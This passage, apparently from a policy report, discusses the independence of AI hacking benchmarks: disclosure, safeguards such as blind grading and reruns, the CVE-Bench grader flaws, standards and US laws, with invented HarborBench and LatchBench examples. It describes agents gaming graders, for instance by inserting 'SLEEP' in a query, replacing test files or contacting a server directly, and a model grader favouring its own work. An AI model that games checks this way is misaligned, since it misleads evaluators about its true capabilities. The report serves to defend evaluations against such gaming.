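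In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, so that they could report having none. This suggests that disclosure rules work best when authors know about them before agreeing to take a company's money or credits. University researchers can often avoid a consulting fee, but they can't test an unreleased model without its developer's cooperation.

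Disclosure may also have no effect. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, ran a randomised trial at a medical journal with about 1,500 manuscripts. Reviewers who received the authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures rated the papers almost identically to reviewers who didn't. The doctors in the experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues did react to funding statements, so the effect may depend on how prominent the information is and whether readers know how to use it.

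Deliberate exaggeration should be less likely with a benchmark than with a jar of coins, because benchmark authors have reputations to protect and other teams can often check their work. The feeling that disclosure gives permission may carry over more easily. Authors who have disclosed that one model got extra instructions might feel they have dealt with the problem, even though readers still don't know how much the instructions changed the score.

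Authors can reduce these problems by reporting how much a conflict of interest affected the results, as well as the conflict itself. For example, if a developer suggested changes, authors could report that the changes raised the developer's score by two points and its rival's by one. Readers then wouldn't have to guess how much to discount the result.

### A model statement

In this invented example, nine authors from Northfield University, Eastmere University and the AI developer Corvid built HarborBench, a benchmark of 300 exploitation tasks. They tested Corvid's public model, Corvid-3, its unreleased model, Corvid-4, and a rival company's public model, Tessel-2. Their disclosure statement includes some awkward facts because listing only reassuring ones would be of little use.

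A public research grant of $210,000 paid the university authors' salaries for this project and Tessel's normal price of $19,000 for the runs of Tessel-2. Corvid gave Northfield $48,000 in credits for the runs of Corvid-3 and paid for the runs of Corvid-4, which it estimates cost $70,000. Two authors work for Corvid and hold shares in it. One Northfield author earned $6,000 as a consultant to Tessel last year, and another has applied to Corvid for access to its next model and is waiting for a decision. The other authors have no financial ties to either company. The university authors designed the tasks and fixed the rules before consulting either company. They then accepted four of Corvid's 11 proposed changes, which raised Corvid-3's score from 21% to 23% and Tessel-2's from 18% to 19%. Tessel did not reply to an invitation to comment. Eastmere ran Corvid-3 and Tessel-2 with their normal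 safeguards on, while Corvid ran Corvid-4 with its external filters off and a page of extra instructions that the other models did not receive. A program graded every attempt, and two Eastmere experts, who did not know which model had made each attempt, disagreed with it on two of 60 chosen at random. Corvid reports that it discarded no attempts, but the university authors cannot confirm that its records are complete. Corvid employees saw 40 of the 300 tasks while Corvid-4 was still in training. Corvid states that it did not train on any of the tasks, which the university authors have not verified, and it has not told them whether it tested other versions of Corvid-4. Corvid had 14 days to read the paper and could require only the removal of confidential information or working exploit code. It required two cuts, both of exploit code, and neither affected a score. The university authors have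 published their agreement with Corvid in full.

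## Rules and technical safeguards that limit a developer's influence

According to HarborBench's disclosure statement, Corvid gave its own model extra instructions, but disclosing this does not remove anything the instructions added to the score. Safeguards can block some of a developer's influence before it affects a result. Some are part of the test itself, and others are rules about who works on the test, who pays for it and who decides what to publish.

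### Safeguards in the test

If evaluators keep tasks from developers, developers can't train or tune their models on them. In July, the US standards agency NIST started a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data in a closed environment (NIST, 2026). The first three tasks involve analysing images, according to NIST's announcement, so the programme doesn't yet cover hacking.

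A team can also compare each model's scores on public and held-out tasks, much as Epoch AI planned to do with FrontierMath. With 700 public tasks and 200 held-out ones, chance alone could produce a gap of about six percentage points for a model that scores 17%, so this comparison would miss a slight advantage.

Held-out tasks work less well for exploits than for maths problems, because most exploit tasks start from a flaw whose fix is already public. A developer can also record held-out tasks when its servers process them, so each task may be secret only the first time it is used. Keeping tasks secret also makes mistakes in them harder to find. Ding and Wu could find the faults in CyberGym because its tasks were public, so a team that keeps its tasks private should let a few outside experts check them.

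A protocol fixed before the runs stops a team from choosing settings, attempts or grading rules after it has seen which ones favour a model. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record their question, methods, required evidence and the system version before testing begins. Evaluators would have to justify any later change and report planned tests separately from exploratory ones. A developer could still test its model privately on similar tasks and then argue for the settings that suited it. The protocol also has to allow for unexpected problems. If a bad setting makes half the runs crash, the team should correct it for every model and publish both sets of results.

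Equal budgets and prompts stop one model from getting special help, but they can also hide what another model can do. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, recommends using the same graders and scoring criteria for every model. It allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, but says evaluators should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

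ExploitGym fell short of both recommendations, since two models had only one judge and Wang and colleagues didn't measure the effect of Mythos Preview's instruction file. But the guidance came out two months after ExploitGym and mainly covers simpler tests, though many of its practices also apply to agents. A joint team could report two scores for each model, one with a common prompt and one with the developer's preferred settings, under the same spending limit. The difference between the scores would show how much the developer's settings mattered. This would roughly double the cost of the runs, and the common prompt might still suit one model better by accident.

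Blind grading prevents deliberate favouritism. The team removes names from the records and shuffles them, so the grader isn't told which model made each attempt. This isn't enough if the grader is one of the tested models. In K-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own work without knowing which work was its own. The grader should therefore come from a party with no model in the test, and can be a human expert, a deterministic program or another developer's model. Even then, a distinctive style may reveal which model made an attempt, and a fair grader can't correct for an attempt that was run unfairly.

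Public code exposes settings that would otherwise be hidden, and public transcripts let outsiders regrade the attempts, but neither reveals runs that the team left out. The team could number every attempt in a public log before starting it, so that a missing result would stand out. If a developer tests its own model, someone else should keep the log.

Outsiders can check for discarded attempts and special treatment by rerunning a random sample of tasks. Kalkar and colleagues want money set aside for such replications, which neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto. Developers have promised much less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 25% on third-party replication because the company offered to work with outsiders only if it thought this necessary and didn't commit to having any evaluation replicated. A rerun can't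 detect a specially configured model, but repeating the sample on the public model after release would help.

### What a checklist found in CVE-Bench

These safeguards are of little use if the test itself is broken. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch faults in tests of AI agents. It has three parts:

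- Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
- Outcome validity means that the grader reports a success if, and only if, the agent completed the task.
- Reporting covers whether the authors share their data and code, admit weaknesses and estimate how much those weaknesses matter.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion. For example, in one benchmark of customer-service tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because those tasks were deliberately impossible and the grader only checked that nothing had changed. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% by replacing the test files with trivial ones.

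They then used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, the benchmark of attacks on web applications, and found two flaws. One was in the grading of an attack that inserts a pause command into a database query and infers what the database contains from how long it takes to reply. The grader searched the database's log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting that word anywhere in its query, even if the database never paused. This inflated performance by 32.5%.

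The second flaw was in the part of the test where an agent had to trick an application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader only checked whether anything had contacted the server, and the agent could do so directly. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious when agents kept passing this part. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers closed the shortcut.

The paper's main claim is that the checklist reduced CVE-Bench's overestimate by 33 percentage points, which security experts confirmed. The reduction must come from runs other than those in the original CVE-Bench paper, where the best score was 12.5%, according to the history of results in *CyberEvolver* (2026). Subtracting 33 points from any published score is therefore not a valid correction.

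Neither flaw resulted from a company's influence. Still, a developer that noticed such a shortcut could gain by not reporting it, since its model might be the best at finding it. Two of the people who exposed the flaws, Zhu and Kellermann, had helped build CVE-Bench, which is encouraging because it shows that insiders can find embarrassing mistakes in their own work if they have a procedure that requires them to check.

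A flawed version of a benchmark can stay in use after its errors are published. Version 2.0 of CVE-Bench included the fixes, but according to *CyberEvolver*, OpenAI's February 2026 report on GPT-5.3-Codex gave a score of 90% on version 1.0, using 34 of the 40 tasks. Zhu and colleagues had published the flaws seven months earlier. The flaws may have inflated that score, and readers can't tell by how much.

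A good correction procedure would number each version of the evaluation, log every error with its date, regrade the stored attempts of every model, and mark old scores as out of date. It would also require the team to decide whether something is an error before anyone calculates which models' scores would change. Otherwise, a developer with staff on the team could argue hardest for the corrections that help its own model.

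### Rules about people and money

Recusal means people with a stake in a decision take no part in it. In a joint benchmark, a developer's employees could explain how their model works but not grade it or settle disputes about its score. Kalkar and colleagues endorse the ban on shareholders and their immediate relatives in AEF-1 (2025), a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

This rule leaves a large gap when a test covers several developers' models, because an OpenAI employee with no Anthropic shares could still grade Claude. Staff from every participating company should therefore stay out of grading. That may be difficult for projects run mostly by companies. Axios reported in summer 2026 that Anthropic was creating a benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners to measure the impact of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. If all the graders came from those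 four companies, barring each company's staff from grading its own model wouldn't address the interests the companies share.

Evaluators need to get the right to publish in writing before they start, while they can still walk away. HarborBench's limits on what Corvid could cut and how long it could take would be a good model for the contract. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a neutral arbitrator settle disputes about access to information, and that "insufficient evidence" count as a valid finding so that a company can't secure a pass by withholding information. Even with these safeguards, a developer could refuse to take part next time.

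Pooled funding keeps an evaluator's income from depending on the company it tests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating could try another agency. Kalkar and colleagues fear the same will happen if AI evaluators compete for developers' business. They propose a law requiring companies to pay into a fund, with an administrator independent of the companies and the evaluators choosing the evaluator for each job.

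Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could start a fund with its founding members' money. This would be quicker, but the members might avoid paying for tests that none of them wanted. Voluntary funds can also run out of money. Meta set up a trust with an initial $130 million over six years for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take the money back, but the board still relies on the company for more.

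The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, may be a better model for university benchmarks. The US government and the vehicle industry fund it jointly, and its committees evaluate projects independently of both. Donations can also support serious work. METR, for example, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But neither kind of funding gives evaluators access to a model that its developer refuses to share.

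US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues propose similarly barring AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. By the same reasoning, Bugcrowd shouldn't sell training environments to a developer and also evaluate that developer's models.

Rotation replaces the evaluators, or at least their leader, after a set number of assessments. It limits the leniency that familiarity can bring, but it also loses experience. A sensible compromise would be to change the leader regularly and keep the technical staff. Brundage and colleagues propose a related rule, a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction.

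| Safeguard | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | In use, for example in Google DeepMind's tests with Pattern Labs |
| Protocol fixed in advance | Proposed by Kalkar and colleagues |
| Same grader for every model | In use in ExploitBench |
| Blind grading | In use in K-Bench, which doesn't test hacking |
| Public code and transcripts | In use in ExploitBench, except for Mythos Preview's transcripts |
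| Reserved sample for outsiders | Proposed, though outsiders already rerun some public benchmarks |
| Published corrections | In use in CVE-Bench |
| Recusal of shareholders | Part of a voluntary standard, AEF-1 |
| Written right to publish | Partly in use, since METR could publish its OpenAI report but OpenAI could redact it |
| Pooled funding | In use in other industries, proposed for AI |
| Rotation of evaluators | Proposed |

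### What current standards mean by independence

Brundage and colleagues, in a paper from the auditing institute AVERI, set the most demanding test. They want auditors to be "free from commercial or political influence" and to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. A benchmark with company employees among its authors would fail this test.

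AEF-1's rule on shares is narrower but much easier to apply, because a person either owns shares or doesn't. At least four people co-wrote both AEF-1 and AVERI's paper: Conrad Stosz, George Balston, Charles Foster and Michael Chen. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weak evidence of a wider consensus. Foster and Chen work for METR, and Stosz works for Transluce, another organisation that studies AI systems. They therefore know the practical problems well, but their employers could gain influence if audits became routine.

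The Frontier Model Forum (2025) represents the companies being tested and asks for weaker limits on their influence. Its report says third-party assessments may "add robust methodological independence" in appropriate contexts. A contractor could provide this by using its own methods, even if the developer paid for the work and chose when to do it. The Forum's separate report on cyber assessments is more useful on method. It concedes that developers draw out their models' abilities in such different ways that their results are hard to compare, which is a good argument for a common protocol.

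The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This means the result should reflect the model rather than a fault in the test, apply outside the laboratory and come out the same when someone repeats the work. Both a joint benchmark with good public code and a developer's private test could meet these requirements, so meeting them doesn't show that an evaluation is independent. The code of practice also expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice.

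A joint benchmark could therefore satisfy the Forum and meet the EU's requirements on validity but still fail AVERI's test. Whether it passed AEF-1 would depend on who owned shares. Authors who call their work independent should name the standard they mean.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, which describe how much an auditor has to take on trust. Level one matches the best current practice. At level two, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At level four, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels three and four aren't yet feasible. Even with a well-designed joint benchmark, readers would still have to trust the developer about some things, such as which version of the model it supplied.

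### What law and government require

Several US rules from 2026 mention independent testing or auditing. The table applies them to a joint evaluation like ExploitGym. The descriptions of the state laws come from Kalkar and colleagues. The last column gives the most likely reading, since nobody has tested these rules in practice.

| Rule | What it does | Would a joint evaluation satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
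| Illinois SB 315, enacted in July | Makes large frontier developers undergo annual independent audits on catastrophic risk from 2028 | No, but an auditor could use the results as evidence |
| California SB 813, enacted in September | Lets organisations apply for state approval as independent verifiers | It isn't required to, and a team with developers' staff would struggle to get approval |
| California AB 1405, enacted in September | Makes AI auditors register with the state by 2029 | Registering wouldn't make the team independent |
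| US framework for testing hacking capability, completed by August | Invites developers to have advanced models tested | Developers don't have to take part, so they have no duty to satisfy |
| White House accord, signed in September | Commits companies to an external auditor, among other measures | No, because a company's own staff can't be its external auditor |

Illinois has the only rule here that requires developers to accept an outside audit. The auditor must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, and the rule's effect will depend largely on how the state interprets the second phrase. A strict reading could exclude any firm that a developer pays, along with academics who rely on large gifts of credits. If the state allows ordinary fees, developers may still be able to choose a friendly auditor.

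California asks would-be verifiers to show "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but no developer has to hire one. Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five verifiers, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This encourages companies to take part, but it also gives them more reason to want a lenient verifier.

The federal framework is voluntary as well. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that it followed an executive order of 2 June and is meant to measure what models can do before wider release. Axios had described the planned federal benchmarking process as classified. Classifying a test keeps dangerous details secret and tasks out of developers' training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the test. The government could learn from such a test how dangerous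 a model is without making any published score more credible.

The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues regard it as an endorsement of self-regulation and fear that it will devalue independent verification. Their organisations promote or carry out AI evaluation, so they have an interest in stricter rules, but a voluntary promise is clearly weaker than Illinois's legal duty.

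Congress is considering a stricter bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, which would require assessments every six months by verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce. Developers are also trying to shape such rules. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An exploit benchmark alone could hardly prove such a risk, so even an alarming score might have no legal effect under that bill.

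### An invented benchmark with three developers

Suppose two universities and three developers, Arden, Brill and Calder, spend $700,000 building LatchBench, a set of 400 exploitation tasks based on repaired flaws. The universities keep the tasks private until the runs begin. Each attempt at a task costs $35, so running all three models once on every task costs $42,000. Arden's unreleased model solves 100 tasks (25%), Brill's solves 84 (21%) and Calder's solves 40 (10%).

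Arden ran its own model with extra instructions and supplied the AI judge. A sceptical reader might suspect that the instructions raised the score by as much as four percentage points, that the judge's leniency added three, and that discarded attempts or other special treatment added eight. If all three suspicions were right, Arden's true score would be only 10%. Four measures could remove most of this doubt.

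| Measure | Extra cost | Possible inflation before | Possible inflation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities fix one protocol for every model | $3,000 | 4 points | 1 point |
| University experts grade a sample of successes blind | $16,000 | 3 points | 1 point |
| An outside team reruns 150 random tasks | $25,750 | 8 points | 5 points |
| Contracts guarantee the right to publish | $4,000 | Doesn't affect the score | Doesn't affect the score |

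The first reduction is a guess, because a common prompt might still suit Arden's model a little better. To check the grading, two experts each spend half an hour on every success in a sample of 60 of Arden's, 60 of Brill's and all 40 of Calder's. This takes 160 hours and costs $100 an hour. If they overturn none of Arden's 60, probably at most five of its 100 successes are spurious, which is about one percentage point of its score on the 400 tasks.

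The rerun costs $15,750 for the three models and $10,000 for staff. Even without bias, two runs won't succeed on exactly the same tasks. If they agree on nine tasks in ten, chance alone could produce a gap of about five points between their scores, so the rerun can't rule out a smaller bias. Arden would have to promise the outside team access before the project began, because it would have little reason to agree after getting a good score.

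Together the measures cost $48,750, about 7% of the project's budget, and reduce the possible inflation from 15 points to 7. If the checks found nothing wrong, readers could be fairly confident that Arden's model solves at least 18% of the tasks, but they still couldn't be sure that it beats Brill's model. Checking whether its four-point lead is real would take several complete reruns at $42,000 each, which is poor value unless somebody has to choose between the two models. The cheaper checks would be enough for a government that wants to know how dangerous these models are.

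Without the contract, readers might never see a bad score, although the contract doesn't change the score itself. Pooled funding, rotation and state approval would help over many projects, but they would take years to set up and would do little to correct this result.

Publishing everything would let anyone check the grading, but the transcripts of successful attempts contain working exploits. Patches exist for the flaws, but many people are slow to install them. Arden's model costs $14,000 for 100 successes, or $140 each, so publishing its transcripts would save very little money for an attacker who had the same model. But Arden hasn't released the model, so the transcripts could give everyone else attacks they couldn't otherwise produce. Even if a model is public, its transcripts could give people exploits that its safety filters would normally block.

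The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, it also recommends "selective disclosure", withholding details such as cyber datasets to prevent misuse and stop developers from training on them. This is reasonable, but a developer could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to hide an embarrassing transcript, so the universities, rather than Arden, should decide what to withhold.

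Suppose the three models exploited 120 different flaws, 90 of them in software that updates itself and 30 in devices that rarely get updates. LatchBench could publish the protocol, the scores and the log of attempts immediately, release the transcripts for the 90 flaws after most users had updated, and show the other transcripts only to a few vetted experts. Because university experts would already have graded a blind sample, releasing the last 30 publicly would add very little credibility and would endanger the people least able to protect themselves.

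The tasks and grading software carry a different risk, because developers could use them to train models to write exploits. The authors could publish 250 tasks with the grader and keep 150 for future tests. Outsiders could then check how the benchmark works, and later scores on the unpublished tasks would still be meaningful. Anyone could still train on the public tasks, so a team that thought its grader was unusually good for training might reasonably share it only with approved researchers.
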